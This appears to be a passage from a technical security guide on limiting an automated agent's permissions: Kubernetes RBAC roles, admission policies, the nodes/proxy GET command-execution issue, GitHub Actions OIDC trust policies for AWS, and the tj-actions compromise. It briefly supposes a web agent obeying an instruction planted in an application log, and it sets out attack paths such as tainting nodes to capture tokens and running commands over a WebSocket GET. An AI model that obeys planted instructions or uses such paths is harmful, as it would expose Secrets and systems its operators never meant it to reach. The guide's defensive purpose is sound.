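apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: restart-web
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["web"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

A RoleBinding in `shop` gives this Role to `web-agent`. With no other bindings, six requests from the agent would have these results:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patch `web` with a new restart time | allowed | The rule matches |
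| Patch the Deployment `checkout` in `shop` | refused | The rule names only `web` |
| Patch a Deployment called `web` in `staging` | refused | The binding covers only `shop` |
| Delete `web` | refused | The rule doesn't include `delete` |
| Read the log of a `web` pod | refused | Pod logs are a separate resource, `pods/log` |
| Patch `web` to run a different program | allowed | The rule matches |

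The last request succeeds because, like the first, it patches `web`, and RBAC doesn't check which fields a patch changes. A Deployment's pod description also specifies the program to run, the service account to run it under, and the Secrets it can read, so the agent can make `web` run any program under any service account in `shop`, with any Secret from that namespace. If the agent followed an instruction that someone had planted in the application's log, this role would not prevent much.

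The agent could instead restart `web` by deleting its pods, which the Deployment replaces. Permission to delete pods wouldn't let the agent change what runs. But Kubernetes generates the pods' names, so the role couldn't list them in advance and would have to cover every pod in the namespace. Deleting pods is therefore a good choice if `web` has a namespace to itself. Another option is a small service that holds the patch permission and accepts only the request "restart web", like the agent-gate wrapper for SSH.

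### Permissions that imply others

Several other permissions allow more than their names suggest. Most of these come from Kubernetes' own list:

| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that start pods | Read any Secret in the namespace and act as any of its service accounts |
| `list` or `watch` Secrets | Read the contents of Secrets as well as their names |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Get tokens for existing service accounts |
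| Create PersistentVolumes (storage for pods) | Reach files on a node's own disk |
| `bind` on a role | Give that role to anyone, including oneself |
| `escalate` on roles | Add permissions to a role that one doesn't have |
| `impersonate` | Act as another user |
| Change admission webhooks (outside services that check requests) | Read objects that others submit, and in some cases alter them |
| `patch` a namespace | Relax security policies that depend on its labels |

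Even a permission to `get` can be dangerous, because `get` on `nodes/proxy` lets its holder run commands in pods.

Administrators often use the ready-made roles `view`, `edit` and `admin`. An agent with `edit` can't change roles, but it can read Secrets and run pods under any service account in the namespace, so it can use the permissions of all those accounts. The `view` role doesn't allow reading Secrets because they may contain service account tokens.

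The Kubernetes documentation describes the boundaries within a namespace as weak and advises operators to put resources that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces. This separation would limit the damage the web agent could do more than any change to its role. If `shop` contained only `web`, the agent and the Secrets that `web` already uses, the agent could still replace the application, but it couldn't use the replacement to get the payroll password.

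### The check against granting permissions one lacks

The API server lets a user create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, at the same scope. Someone who can read Secrets only in `shop` can't create a ClusterRole for reading Secrets everywhere. To create or change a binding, the user must likewise have every permission in the role it refers to. Without these checks, anyone who could create roles and bindings could make themselves an administrator. The API server makes the checks even in clusters that use a system other than roles and bindings for authorization.

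The verbs `escalate` and `bind` are deliberate exceptions to the rule that an account can't grant permissions it lacks. `escalate` lets an account create or change roles that contain such permissions, and `bind` lets it create bindings to those roles. An administrator can limit `bind` to named roles, for example so that a team leader can give colleagues only `view` and `edit` in the team's namespace.

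The check compares only the rules themselves, not the access they indirectly allow. The web agent can't create a role that reads Secrets, but it can change `web` so that the pods read them.

### Checking the contents of a change

*KubeFence* (2025), a paper on restricting requests to the API server, points out that a user whom RBAC limits to one type of object can still use every feature of that type. Admission plugins such as NodeRestriction can further limit what the user can do, and administrators can add their own admission policies. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*, plugins run in two phases, with mutating plugins, which can alter the object, running before validating plugins, which can only accept or refuse it.

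One built-in plugin, Pod Security admission, can refuse pods with dangerous settings, such as those that would give a pod control of its node. For other rules, an administrator can write a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. The main part of one for the web agent could be:

```
matchConditions:
- name: web-agent-only
  expression: request.userInfo.username == "system:serviceaccount:shop:web-agent"
validations:
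- expression: object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
- expression: object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas
```

The first expression applies the policy only to the agent. The second compares the Deployment before and after an update and blocks any change to the programs, service account or Secrets of its pods. The third prevents the agent from changing the number of copies, since setting it to zero would shut down the application. With this policy, the first of the six requests in the table still succeeds and the last fails.

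The agent could still add other annotations to the pod description. Some add-ons take instructions from annotations, so a stricter policy would allow only the restart time to change. The policy also needs its own binding to take effect. If someone deletes the policy or its binding, the agent can replace the program again, and its restarts will work as before, so the deletion may go unnoticed.

Admission policies don't apply to reads, so they can't directly stop someone with the right RBAC permission from reading a Secret. *KubeKeeper* (Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis) uses admission webhooks to encrypt each Secret before the cluster stores it. Only pods authorized by the Secret's owner get the key, so someone who steals a token with permission to read every Secret gets only encrypted data. The prototype keeps a master key inside its container images, a practice its developers advise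 against in real use.

### Permissions in third-party applications

Administrators write only some of the roles in a cluster. Third-party applications for storage, networking or monitoring come with installation files that create their own service accounts and roles, often with ClusterRoleBindings. *Take Over the Whole Cluster* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) investigates what an intruder in control of one node could do with those permissions.

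The researchers examined all 153 projects then listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes. They followed each project's official instructions to install it in a test cluster with two worker nodes. They then used a script to search for components that could read Secrets across the cluster or otherwise gain an administrator's permissions, and for components that could force other pods to move. They tested the attacks by hand.

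The main example is KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines in a cluster. One of its components runs on every node and could change any node's record. Another component, the operator, runs on only one node at a time and could read every Secret in the cluster. An intruder who had captured one node could use the first component's token to taint all the others, so that Kubernetes moved the operator to the captured node. The intruder could then take the operator's token and read all the Secrets. The Node authorizer couldn't prevent this, because the requests to taint nodes and read Secrets used service accounts instead of the node's certificate.

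Yang and colleagues found potential risks in a third (51) of the 153 projects. In 5 of them, an intruder needed only a component that runs on every node to carry out an attack, and in 6 the intruder had to combine two components of the same project, as with KubeVirt. The other 40 were dangerous only when combined with another application in the same cluster. The researchers flagged only 2 of the 20 projects in the CNCF's most mature category, but 16 of the 38 in the middle one and 33 of the 95 in the earliest. They also tested the add-ons that four cloud services offered during cluster set-up, and flagged 3 of 14 at Google, 3 of 13 at Amazon, 2 of 7 at Microsoft and 9 of 13 at Alibaba.

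The title somewhat overstates the evidence. In most of the attacks, the intruder takes over the cluster by finding an administrator's token among the Secrets, which, according to the paper, works only if such a token exists. The test cluster ran version 1.25, which no longer creates token Secrets automatically. Even without such a token, being able to read every password in a cluster is serious. The paper's account of another project, OpenFeature, is harder to accept. Its component could reportedly raise any service account's permissions because it could update ClusterRoleBindings. But the API server's check applies to those updates too, so the component should have been able to grant only permissions it already had.

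Of the 51 projects, 32 had replied by publication and 10 had fixed the problem. Eight reports received CVE numbers. The fixes were mostly simple. KubeVirt listed the names of the Secrets its operator needed, and Kubewarden, which enforces policies, replaced cluster-wide access to Secrets with access in its own namespace.

### Newer measurements

*EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls only one pod, because taking over a node is difficult. Its tool analyses the program in each pod to find which permissions it uses, and compares these with the ones its installation files request. In 108 CNCF applications, it found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods belonging to 50 of them. About 95% of its findings were correct, and nine received CVE numbers. This is probably the best evidence that the permissions are unnecessary, because the tool checks them against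 the code.

Rostamipoor and colleagues examined the configuration files of 498 applications, including 176 from the CNCF, without installing them. They found permissions that could expose Secrets in 202 of the applications, including 79 from the CNCF. Of those 202 applications, 170 could read Secrets directly, and 159 could get at them by creating or changing pods. These figures include permissions that are off by default, because the researchers assumed the riskiest settings for each application. Yang and colleagues' script had the opposite weakness, since it detected only permissions that the standard installation turned on. When Rostamipoor and colleagues ran both tools on 40 applications, Yang's script missed 94 permissions related to Secrets.

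The newest figures are from RBAC Atlas (2026), a public catalogue that Lenin Alevski created. Its scan of 257 open-source projects on 18 June 2026 found that 171 had permissions it rates as critical and 54 had no RBAC permissions. The ratings measure how dangerous a permission is, whether or not the project needs it. For example, a backup tool may need to read every Secret, but anyone who takes over the tool can read them too.

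These percentages don't show whether the problem is growing, because each group counted something different. They suggest that an administrator should read an application's ClusterRoles before installing it, and look first for access to Secrets, permission to start pods, and asterisks, which also cover object types added to the cluster later. Removing a permission can break the application, sometimes only when it performs a rare task such as an upgrade. The audit log shows which permissions an application has used, so the safest approach is to collect a few weeks of records, including an upgrade, before removing the unused ones.

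## A read-only Kubernetes permission that could run commands

In January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton showed that the Kubernetes permission `get` on `nodes/proxy` let its holder run commands in other programs' containers. Many monitoring applications come with a ClusterRole that includes this permission. It looks like a careful choice because `get` only allows reading in most rules, and a monitoring agent only has to read.

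Suppose the company monitors its cluster with an agent called `node-metrics`, which measures how much memory and processor time each pod uses. A copy runs on each node, and all copies share a service account that has `get` on `nodes/proxy`. Someone who took over the copy on node-a could use its token to run a command in the `payroll` pod on node-b and read the database password there.

### The kubelet's own web service

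Besides starting pods, every kubelet runs a web service, usually on port 10250. Other programs can use it to read metrics and logs, check the node's health, and list the node's pods with their full descriptions. They can also run a command in a container, attach to a program already running there, or open a network connection to it. The API server uses this service when a developer runs a command in a pod with the standard tools.

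Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains how the kubelet decides whether to serve a request. By default the kubelet allows every request, even from anonymous callers, but most Kubernetes providers configure it to check with the API server. The kubelet then uses the API server to identify the owner of the request's token, and sends the server a SubjectAccessReview, a query about whether that owner has a particular permission.

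The query contains a verb and a subresource (a part of an object with its own permissions, such as `nodes/metrics`). The kubelet gets the verb from the web request's HTTP method, translating GET, which fetches something, into `get` and POST, which submits something, into `create`. It gets the subresource from the path, the part of the address that selects a function. Metrics, resource statistics and the node's own logs have long had their own subresources. Until recently, nearly everything else, from the health check to running commands, came under `nodes/proxy`.

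The query also includes the node's name, but not a pod or a namespace, so no role can limit `nodes/proxy` to one team's pods. A role can list particular nodes, but the copies of `node-metrics` share a service account, so their role would have to list every node. Nothing restricts each copy to its own node's pods the way the Node authorizer restricts each kubelet.

### Why monitoring agents had the permission

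Some agents needed `nodes/proxy` for a harmless task, such as reading a kubelet's pod list or health check. Kubelets used to provide both on a separate port that required no login. After Kubernetes turned that port off by default, agents moved to port 10250, where both required `nodes/proxy`. *KEP-2862* (2024), the Kubernetes proposal for finer permissions, gives this as the main reason so many agents had the permission.

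Other agents had it because nobody had removed it. In a post to a mailing list for users of Prometheus, a popular monitoring program, Simpson (2023), in *Is there any reason prometheus should have nodes/proxy permissions in ClusterRole*, asked what the permission was for. A security scanner had flagged it in the copy of Prometheus that comes with Kubecost, a tool for tracking costs. Simpson had removed it and found no change in the metrics. The chart's developers couldn't justify the permission but insisted on keeping it. (A chart is a package of installation files for a Kubernetes application.)

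Ben Kochie replied that the permission was probably left over from an older method, once the default, of collecting metrics through the API server's proxy. The API server requires `nodes/proxy` for any request it forwards to a kubelet, even one for metrics. Kochie also warned Simpson that security scanners often raise false alarms. Almost three years later, the Kubecost chart and the main Prometheus chart still mentioned the permission.

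The CIS benchmark, a widely used security checklist, recommends minimizing access to `nodes/proxy`, and ARMO's automated check for this, *C-0279*, rates violations as medium severity. But according to the blog post *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production*, many security teams restricted `create` on `nodes/proxy` and treated `get` as low risk.

### How a GET request could run a command

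To run a command interactively, a client needs a connection on which both sides can send data at any time. WebSocket is a standard protocol for such connections, and it requires each one to open with a GET request, whatever the client will use it for.

If an intruder with the agent's token opens a WebSocket connection to the command function of node-b's kubelet, the kubelet handles the request like this:

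1. It has the API server check the token and learns that the caller is `node-metrics`.
2. It reads the method, GET, and translates it into the verb `get`.
3. It compares the path with its short list of functions that have their own subresources. Running commands isn't on the list, so the request falls into the general category, `proxy`.
4. It sends the API server a query about whether `node-metrics` may `get` `nodes/proxy` on node-b. The agent's role allows this, so the answer is yes.
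5. It opens the connection and has the container software on the node run the command in `payroll`.

After step 4, the kubelet never checks whether the agent may run commands. Helton also sent a POST request to the same function with the same token. The kubelet translated POST into `create`, which the role didn't include, and refused the request. Both requests would have had the same effect in the container and differed only in how they opened the connection.

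An administrator couldn't have discovered this by reading the role. A role lists only names and verbs, and what they permit depends on the code that maps requests to them. Here that code was in the kubelet, and the table of paths in Kubernetes' documentation included running commands under "all others".

### How many clusters were exposed

Helton tested versions 1.34 and 1.35, the newest at the time. An intruder needed a token with the permission and a network connection to port 10250 on the target node. The kubelet can run commands in every container on its node, so the intruder could reach system pods as well as applications. An intruder who could also reach the nodes that run the API server and its database could take over the whole cluster.

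A quick search by Helton found 69 charts that mentioned `nodes/proxy`, including charts for Prometheus, Grafana, Datadog, Elastic and OpenTelemetry. This is a count of packages, so it is a poor measure of how many clusters were at risk. Eleven of the charts came from one company, Loft, and some charts grant the permission only if an administrator turns on an optional feature. But a search for the name would miss any role that grants the permission through an asterisk.

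The risk was greater if the same account had other permissions. In *nodes/proxy GET*, the blogger zwindler (2026) points out that an account belonging to Rook, which manages storage in a cluster, could also read every Secret. Someone who took over Rook's operator could have read the keys for encrypted disks and then run commands in any pod the operator could reach.

### A permission check in the audit log, but no command

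Clients can reach the kubelet's functions through the API server or by connecting to the kubelet directly. *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* (Limanowski and Brown, 2026) compares the two routes. If audit logging is on, the API server records each request it forwards, including the command. If the client connects directly, the log shows only the kubelet's SubjectAccessReview. Limanowski and Brown work for Horizon3.ai, which sells a security test that covers this weakness.

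That entry is poor evidence. The kubelet sends the query, so the log lists the kubelet as the user. The agent's name is in the body of the query, which the API server records only at a more detailed logging level. The query is also the same whether the client requests a container's log or asks to run a command in the container. Because the kubelet caches recent answers, a command may not produce an entry if the agent has just made a legitimate request of the same kind.

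Admission policies don't apply to direct connections to the kubelet either, according to the Kubernetes guide to ways around the API server. A policy like the one in the previous section can stop the web agent from changing which program `web` runs, but it can't stop someone from running a command inside `web` through the kubelet.

In May 2026, Elastic, which makes security and monitoring software, published *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* (2026), a rule for detecting misuse of `nodes/proxy`. The rule flags requests that the API server forwards to a kubelet, except those to common monitoring paths. It can't detect direct connections to the kubelet, because they never pass through the API server. To detect those, an operator needs network records for port 10250 or software on the node that reports which programs start inside containers.

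### The decision not to fix it

Helton reported the behaviour to the Kubernetes security team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the team replied that the behaviour was intended and would not get a CVE number. Helton published the findings three days later. On 28 January, Kubernetes developers strengthened the warnings in the documentation, which now states that `get` on `nodes/proxy` is not a read-only permission.

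The team agreed that `nodes/proxy` was risky but objected to the obvious fix of requiring both `get` and `create` to run a command. Both the kubelet and the API server would have needed this extra check, and the team called that design brittle, architecturally wrong and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring agents narrower permissions so that they would no longer need `nodes/proxy`, and to consider phasing it out later.

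The API server would need the check because it forwards requests to the kubelet under its own identity, which has every verb on `nodes/proxy`. If the kubelet alone were stricter, it would still accept a command that the API server, acting as a confused deputy, forwarded for a client with only `get`.

Helton's best counterargument was that Kubernetes had just fixed the same mistake elsewhere. Developers normally run commands through a different resource, `pods/exec`, which is meant to require `create`, but a WebSocket connection needed only `get` there too. In the feature request *Additional authorization to WebSocket stream*, Red Hat asked for a second check because the behaviour could confuse customers. Few people noticed while kubectl, the standard command-line tool, used another protocol that opens with POST. When kubectl switched to WebSocket in version 1.31, some accounts that seemed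 to have read-only access could run commands with it, as Rory McCune described in *When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (2024). In version 1.35 the API server began to require `create` on `pods/exec` for either protocol, and a comment in the code describes the earlier behaviour as an unexpected side effect.

A request for `pods/exec` names the function, so the API server can identify it as a request to run a command. To protect `nodes/proxy` in the same way, the server would have to interpret a path meant for another program and keep its list of dangerous paths up to date with that program, so the team's worry about brittleness has some basis.

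It is a weaker reason for leaving the kubelet unchanged. The kubelet can identify which of its functions run commands, and its code already sorts paths into categories. A check there would have blocked direct connections and left an intruder only the route through the API server, where the audit log records the command. The check might have broken a few tools that rely on `get` to run commands, but the API server's developers accepted that risk when they changed `pods/exec`.

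Helton's argument that the two routes to the kubelet had different rules was less convincing. Helton's POST request through the API server failed, while a WebSocket connection directly to the kubelet succeeded. But the test changed the HTTP method as well as the route, and the difference in method is enough to explain the result.

### Narrower permissions in version 1.36

Kubernetes 1.36, released on 22 April 2026, made the narrower permissions a permanent feature. They had been on by default since version 1.33, but operators could still turn them off. The table lists the permission that the kubelet requires for each function when a client connects directly:

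| Function | Up to version 1.32 | Version 1.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Read metrics | `nodes/metrics` | `nodes/metrics` |
| Read resource statistics | `nodes/stats` | `nodes/stats` |
| Read the node's own logs | `nodes/log` | `nodes/log` |
| List the node's pods | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/pods` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Check the kubelet's health | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/healthz` or `nodes/proxy` |
| Read the kubelet's settings | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/configz` or `nodes/proxy` |
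| Read a container's log | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |
| Run a command in a container | `nodes/proxy` | `nodes/proxy` |

Only three of these permissions are new, although some accounts of the release describe them all as new. For the functions they cover, the kubelet first checks the new permission and, if the client doesn't have it, checks `nodes/proxy`. This fallback keeps existing agents working after an upgrade, but leaves their old permissions as powerful as before. Version 1.33 did not stop clients with `get` on `nodes/proxy` from running commands, contrary to `zwindler`'s post, and the documentation for 1.36 still warns about this.

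To benefit from the change, an administrator has to rewrite the agent's role. Kubernetes gives an example in its announcement of the feature. For `node-metrics`, the old rule would be:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/proxy"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The new rule would be:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/metrics", "nodes/stats"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

With the new rule, someone who steals the agent's token can find out how much memory `payroll` uses, but can't read its log or run commands in it. If the agent collects metrics through the API server, it will have to be reconfigured to connect to each kubelet directly, because the API server still requires `nodes/proxy` for anything it forwards. This role would have worked before version 1.36 too, since `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` are older than the new feature.

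An agent that lists pods needs `nodes/pods` as well. That is much safer than `nodes/proxy`, though it still exposes any passwords in the pods' descriptions. Kubelets can run up to three versions behind the API server, and one too old to recognize `nodes/pods` will deny access to an agent that has only that permission. An agent that reads container logs from the kubelet still needs `nodes/proxy`, unless its developers have it read them through the API server with the separate `pods/log` permission.

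### Changes to the monitoring tools

Some projects changed their defaults within months. Rook removed `nodes/proxy` from its roles in version 1.19.1, according to zwindler. OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for collecting monitoring data, changed its chart to use `nodes/pods` on Kubernetes 1.33 or later and `nodes/proxy` on older versions. Administrators who write their own OpenTelemetry roles have to make the change themselves. zwindler found it painful to work out from several sets of documentation which permissions each collector needed.

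Datadog's developers opened an issue about their chart in late January. RBAC Atlas lists `get`, `list` and `watch` on `nodes/proxy` for Elastic's monitoring agent and rates the permission critical. An administrator should check the roles deployed in the cluster, since an updated chart doesn't change an application's permissions until someone upgrades the application.

According to the monitoring company SigNoz, Google blocks `nodes/proxy` altogether on GKE Autopilot, a version of Kubernetes in which Google manages the nodes. Monitoring tools therefore have to work without that permission there.

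On other clusters, an operator can block connections to port 10250 from pods that have no reason to use it, although an agent that collects metrics directly from kubelets needs that port. An admission policy can also refuse any new role that includes `nodes/proxy`. It should exempt the built-in role that the API server uses to reach kubelets. It also has to check for roles that list their resources as `*` or `*/proxy`, which grant the same access.

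## Build jobs that exchange an identity token for cloud access

A narrow role limits what an agent can do after it logs in, but the agent first needs a credential to log in, and someone has to store that credential safely. The SSH deploy job, for instance, needed a credential to prove its identity to the CA. Some build services now issue each job a signed token that identifies it, which a cloud service accepts in place of a stored password or key.

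Suppose the company keeps the code for its public website on GitHub, which hosts Git repositories, in a repository called `web` under the organization `example-co`. Whenever someone changes the main branch, GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, starts a temporary machine called a runner. The job on the runner builds the site and uploads the files to a storage bucket at Amazon Web Services (AWS), following the steps listed in a repository file called a workflow.

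### The older method

An administrator used to create an AWS user for the job, generate an access key for that user, and save the key on GitHub as a secret. GitHub gave the job the same key at every run. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* points out that this method requires the administrator's company to keep a copy of a cloud credential outside the cloud.

An access key has no expiry date, so anyone who copies it can use it until an administrator deactivates it. AWS's log will list the thief's requests under the job's user, mixed in with the job's own.

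### The exchange, step by step

OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for identity tokens, built on OAuth. To use it, an administrator registers GitHub with the AWS account as an issuer of tokens and creates an AWS role for the job. A Kubernetes Role is only a list of permissions, but an AWS role is an identity that a caller can take on for a limited time. Each run then goes like this:

1. The workflow gives the job the permission `id-token: write`. Despite the name, this only lets the job request an identity token.
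2. A step in the job asks GitHub for a token with the audience `sts.amazonaws.com`. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the runner has the address for this request, and a bearer token that authorizes it, in two environment variables.
3. GitHub returns a signed JSON Web Token that describes the job.
4. The job sends this token to AWS's Security Token Service (STS) and names the role it wants. The call needs no AWS credential.
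5. STS verifies the signature, issuer and dates. It then compares the audience and subject with the role's trust policy, which lists the conditions for taking on the role.
6. STS returns temporary credentials, made up of a key ID, a secret key and a session token. The job uses them to sign its requests to the storage service.

(A Kubernetes cluster can also act as the issuer, so a pod can make the same exchange with a service account token.)

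The token could contain the following claims. They follow an example that GitHub publishes, with some left out and the times written as dates:

```
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-co/web:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "repository_id": "74",
  "repository_owner_id": "65",
  "event_name": "push",
  "actor": "alice",
  "run_id": "4812",
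  "iat": "2026-12-01 14:00:00",
  "exp": "2026-12-01 14:05:00"
}
```

The trust policy names GitHub as the issuer and sets these conditions:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-co/web:ref:refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Both values match, so the job gets the role. Every repository on GitHub shares the same issuer, and a job can choose its own audience, so a stranger's job could pass every check except the one on the subject. GitHub's reference suggests that a condition on the default audience, the address of the repository's owner, can restrict a role to one organization, but the subject is the safer claim to rely on because jobs can ask for a different audience.

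### Which jobs a trust policy admits

Administrators often put an asterisk in the subject condition so that one role can serve several jobs. The table compares the exact condition above with two wildcards, for jobs that all request the right audience:

| Job | Only `main` in `web` | `repo:example-co/web:*` | `repo:example-co/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to `main` in `web` | admits | admits | admits |
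| Change to the branch `test` in `web` | refuses | admits | admits |
| Pull request (a proposed change) in `web` | refuses | admits | admits |
| Job in `web` that uses the environment `prod` | refuses | admits | admits |
| Change to `main` in `newsletter` | refuses | refuses | admits |
| Change to `main` in a stranger's `web` | refuses | refuses | refuses |

With the first wildcard, anyone who can push a branch to `web` can take the role, because they can edit the workflow on their own branch and have it request a token. With the second, anyone with write access to any repository in the organization can take it. For this reason, BoostSecurity, a security firm, advises giving such a role minimal permissions. With the exact condition, access depends on who can change `main`, so the company's GitHub settings now help determine who can reach its cloud.

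An administrator can easily end up with the broadest of these policies. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the form for creating a role requires only the organization's name and fills in asterisks for the repository and branch if the administrator leaves them blank.

The exact condition also blocks legitimate jobs that use a GitHub environment, which is a named deployment target that can have its own rules, such as which branches may deploy to it. For these jobs, the subject names the environment instead of the branch. Changing the condition to `environment:prod` fixes the job, but AWS will no longer check the branch. Unless the environment itself restricts branches, a job on any branch could use that environment.

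For years there was no good way to require both a particular branch and a particular environment. The subject alone couldn't express the combination, so people used wildcards, according to Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy. In February 2026, AWS began letting trust policies check selected GitHub claims individually (AWS, 2026).

### Roles that any GitHub user could take

If a trust policy checks the audience but not the subject, a job in any repository on GitHub can take the role. Gebala, who develops a tool for auditing cloud accounts, writes that Datadog Security Labs found more than 500 AWS roles with this mistake in early 2026. It is hard to tell from that number what share of roles have the mistake.

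AWS now refuses to save a trust policy for GitHub if the subject condition is missing or is only a wildcard. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* states that this check runs only when someone creates or edits a policy, so it doesn't fix older roles. The rule as described would also permit `repo:*`, which admits every repository on GitHub but isn't only a wildcard.

The problem also affects services other than GitHub. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* identified more than twenty companies whose services can log in to AWS this way. If a customer's role lacks the right condition, an attacker could sign up with the same company and gain access to that role. The claim to check varies by company. For example, AWS requires a condition on the subject for GitLab, but on the audience for Vercel.

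### Names that change hands

Even an exact subject can admit a stranger if it contains only names. Suppose the company gives up the name `example-co` and someone else registers it. They can create a repository called `web` and get tokens with the old subject, and AWS will accept them if the company has left the role in place. To prevent this, GitHub (2026) added permanent ID numbers to the subject. The job's subject would now be:

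```
repo:example-co@65/web@74:ref:refs/heads/main
```

Repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026 use this format. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in.

GitHub's first version joined the name and number with a hyphen, which was dangerous because GitHub names can contain hyphens. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* explains that an attacker could have registered an organization called `example-co-65`, created a repository called `web-74`, and kept the old format. Once the company opted in to the new format, its subject would have been identical to the attacker's. GitHub withdrew its announcement after six hours and turned the feature off the next day. The current format uses `@`, which GitHub doesn't allow in names. The comma flaw in sshd was a similar mistake.

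Changing formats breaks existing trust policies, even those with wildcards, because `repo:example-co/*` doesn't match a subject that starts with `repo:example-co@65/`. An administrator might shorten the pattern to `repo:example-co*`, which would get the jobs working but also admit any organization whose name starts with `example-co`. Copying the full new subject, which GitHub lets you preview, is much safer. Microsoft's cloud identity service, Entra, matches the subject in the same way, and *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (Microsoft, 2026) explains how to make the change there.

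### What the job can do with the role

The trust policy controls who may take the role, and a separate permissions policy controls what the role can do. A new role has no permissions until someone attaches a permissions policy. If an administrator gives the website's role full control of the AWS account, even a precise trust policy won't limit what a hijacked job can do with that role. If the role can only write to the website's bucket, a careless trust policy exposes only the website, though an intruder could still put hostile code on every page.

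Suppose the role can list, read, write and delete files in the bucket, because a monthly clean-up job needs to delete old ones. The daily deployment never deletes anything. When it takes the role, it can send STS a session policy, a further list of permissions that applies only to that session:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
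    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-site/*"
  }]
}
```

A request succeeds only if both policies allow it, so the deployment can upload a page but not delete one. A session policy can't add permissions, so the job couldn't read the payroll bucket even if the session policy listed it by mistake. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* works through a similar case and shows how the bucket's own policy can forbid everyone from deleting objects.

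Session policies are limited as a defence because the caller chooses them. They protect against a mistake in the deployment script, or against a program that receives the narrowed credentials from the job. But if hostile code in the job can request an identity token itself, it can take the role again without a session policy and get all the role's permissions. To prevent deployments from ever deleting files, the company needs a second role with fewer permissions.

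### How long access lasts, and what the log shows

With the exchange, GitHub no longer stores an AWS key that someone could steal. The identity token in GitHub's example lasts five minutes. It is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it in that time can exchange it from another machine.

GitHub's documentation describes the temporary credentials as valid only for a single job, but AWS doesn't end them when the job finishes. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, they last an hour by default, and the caller can ask for as little as 15 minutes or as much as the role's maximum, which an administrator can set to between one and twelve hours. With the default, credentials issued at the start of a two-minute deployment keep working for 58 minutes after it ends. Editing the role's trust policy doesn't end existing sessions, so an administrator who discovers that credentials were stolen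 also has to change the role's permissions, for example by denying everything to sessions that started before a certain time.

AWS's log, CloudTrail, can record the token's subject at each exchange, which identifies the repository and, in this case, the branch, but not the run. The job can include its run number when it names the session, but hostile code could choose any name. Services that read the whole token can identify the exact job from the `check_run_id` claim, which GitHub (2025) added.

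### The tj-actions compromise

Most workflows use actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish. These steps run on the same machine as the company's own steps, with the same environment variables. If the job has `id-token: write`, a published step can request the same identity token and assume the same role. AWS can't tell which step requested the token, because the token describes the job, not the step.

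In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub action that lists the files a change affects (CVE-2025-30066). *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) puts the compromise at 16:57:45 UTC on 14 March. Workflows usually refer to an action by a tag, such as `v45`, which the action's owner can move to a different version of the code. The attacker moved all 361 tags to a malicious version that searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them, encoded, in the job's log. In public repositories, anyone could read the log.

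CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US government's advisory, lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, tokens for publishing npm packages, and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets. The figure of over 23,000 affected repositories in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) is roughly the number that used the action. Far fewer ran it during the attack. The security firm Endor Labs examined 5,416 repositories that referred to the action and found that 614 had run it in that period and 218 of those had leaked secrets, as Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports.

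GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 603 secrets. Of these, 466 were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each job, which expire when the job ends or after 24 hours at most. The other 137 included AWS keys, passwords for the software registry Docker Hub, and personal access tokens. The true total is probably higher, because the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted their logs.

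These numbers are good evidence for short-lived credentials. Most of the 466 tokens were useless by the time a stranger read the logs, while a stored AWS key would have worked until someone replaced it. GitGuardian could verify only 1% of the leaked secrets as still valid, which it attributes partly to their owners acting quickly.

The attack is a weaker test of what happens when hostile code uses a credential during the job, because the malicious version only printed what it found and didn't take any cloud roles. An attacker could have had the code request an identity token and use the role immediately, and a short lifetime gives little protection against that.

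The same attacker had already tried something closer to this against the first target, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks. Less than two hours before moving the tags, the attacker used a special version of the action to get a token that could write to one of Coinbase's repositories. The workflow had given its job every write permission. Coinbase's maintainer removed the workflow after a security report, and the attacker could not use the company's secrets or publish packages.

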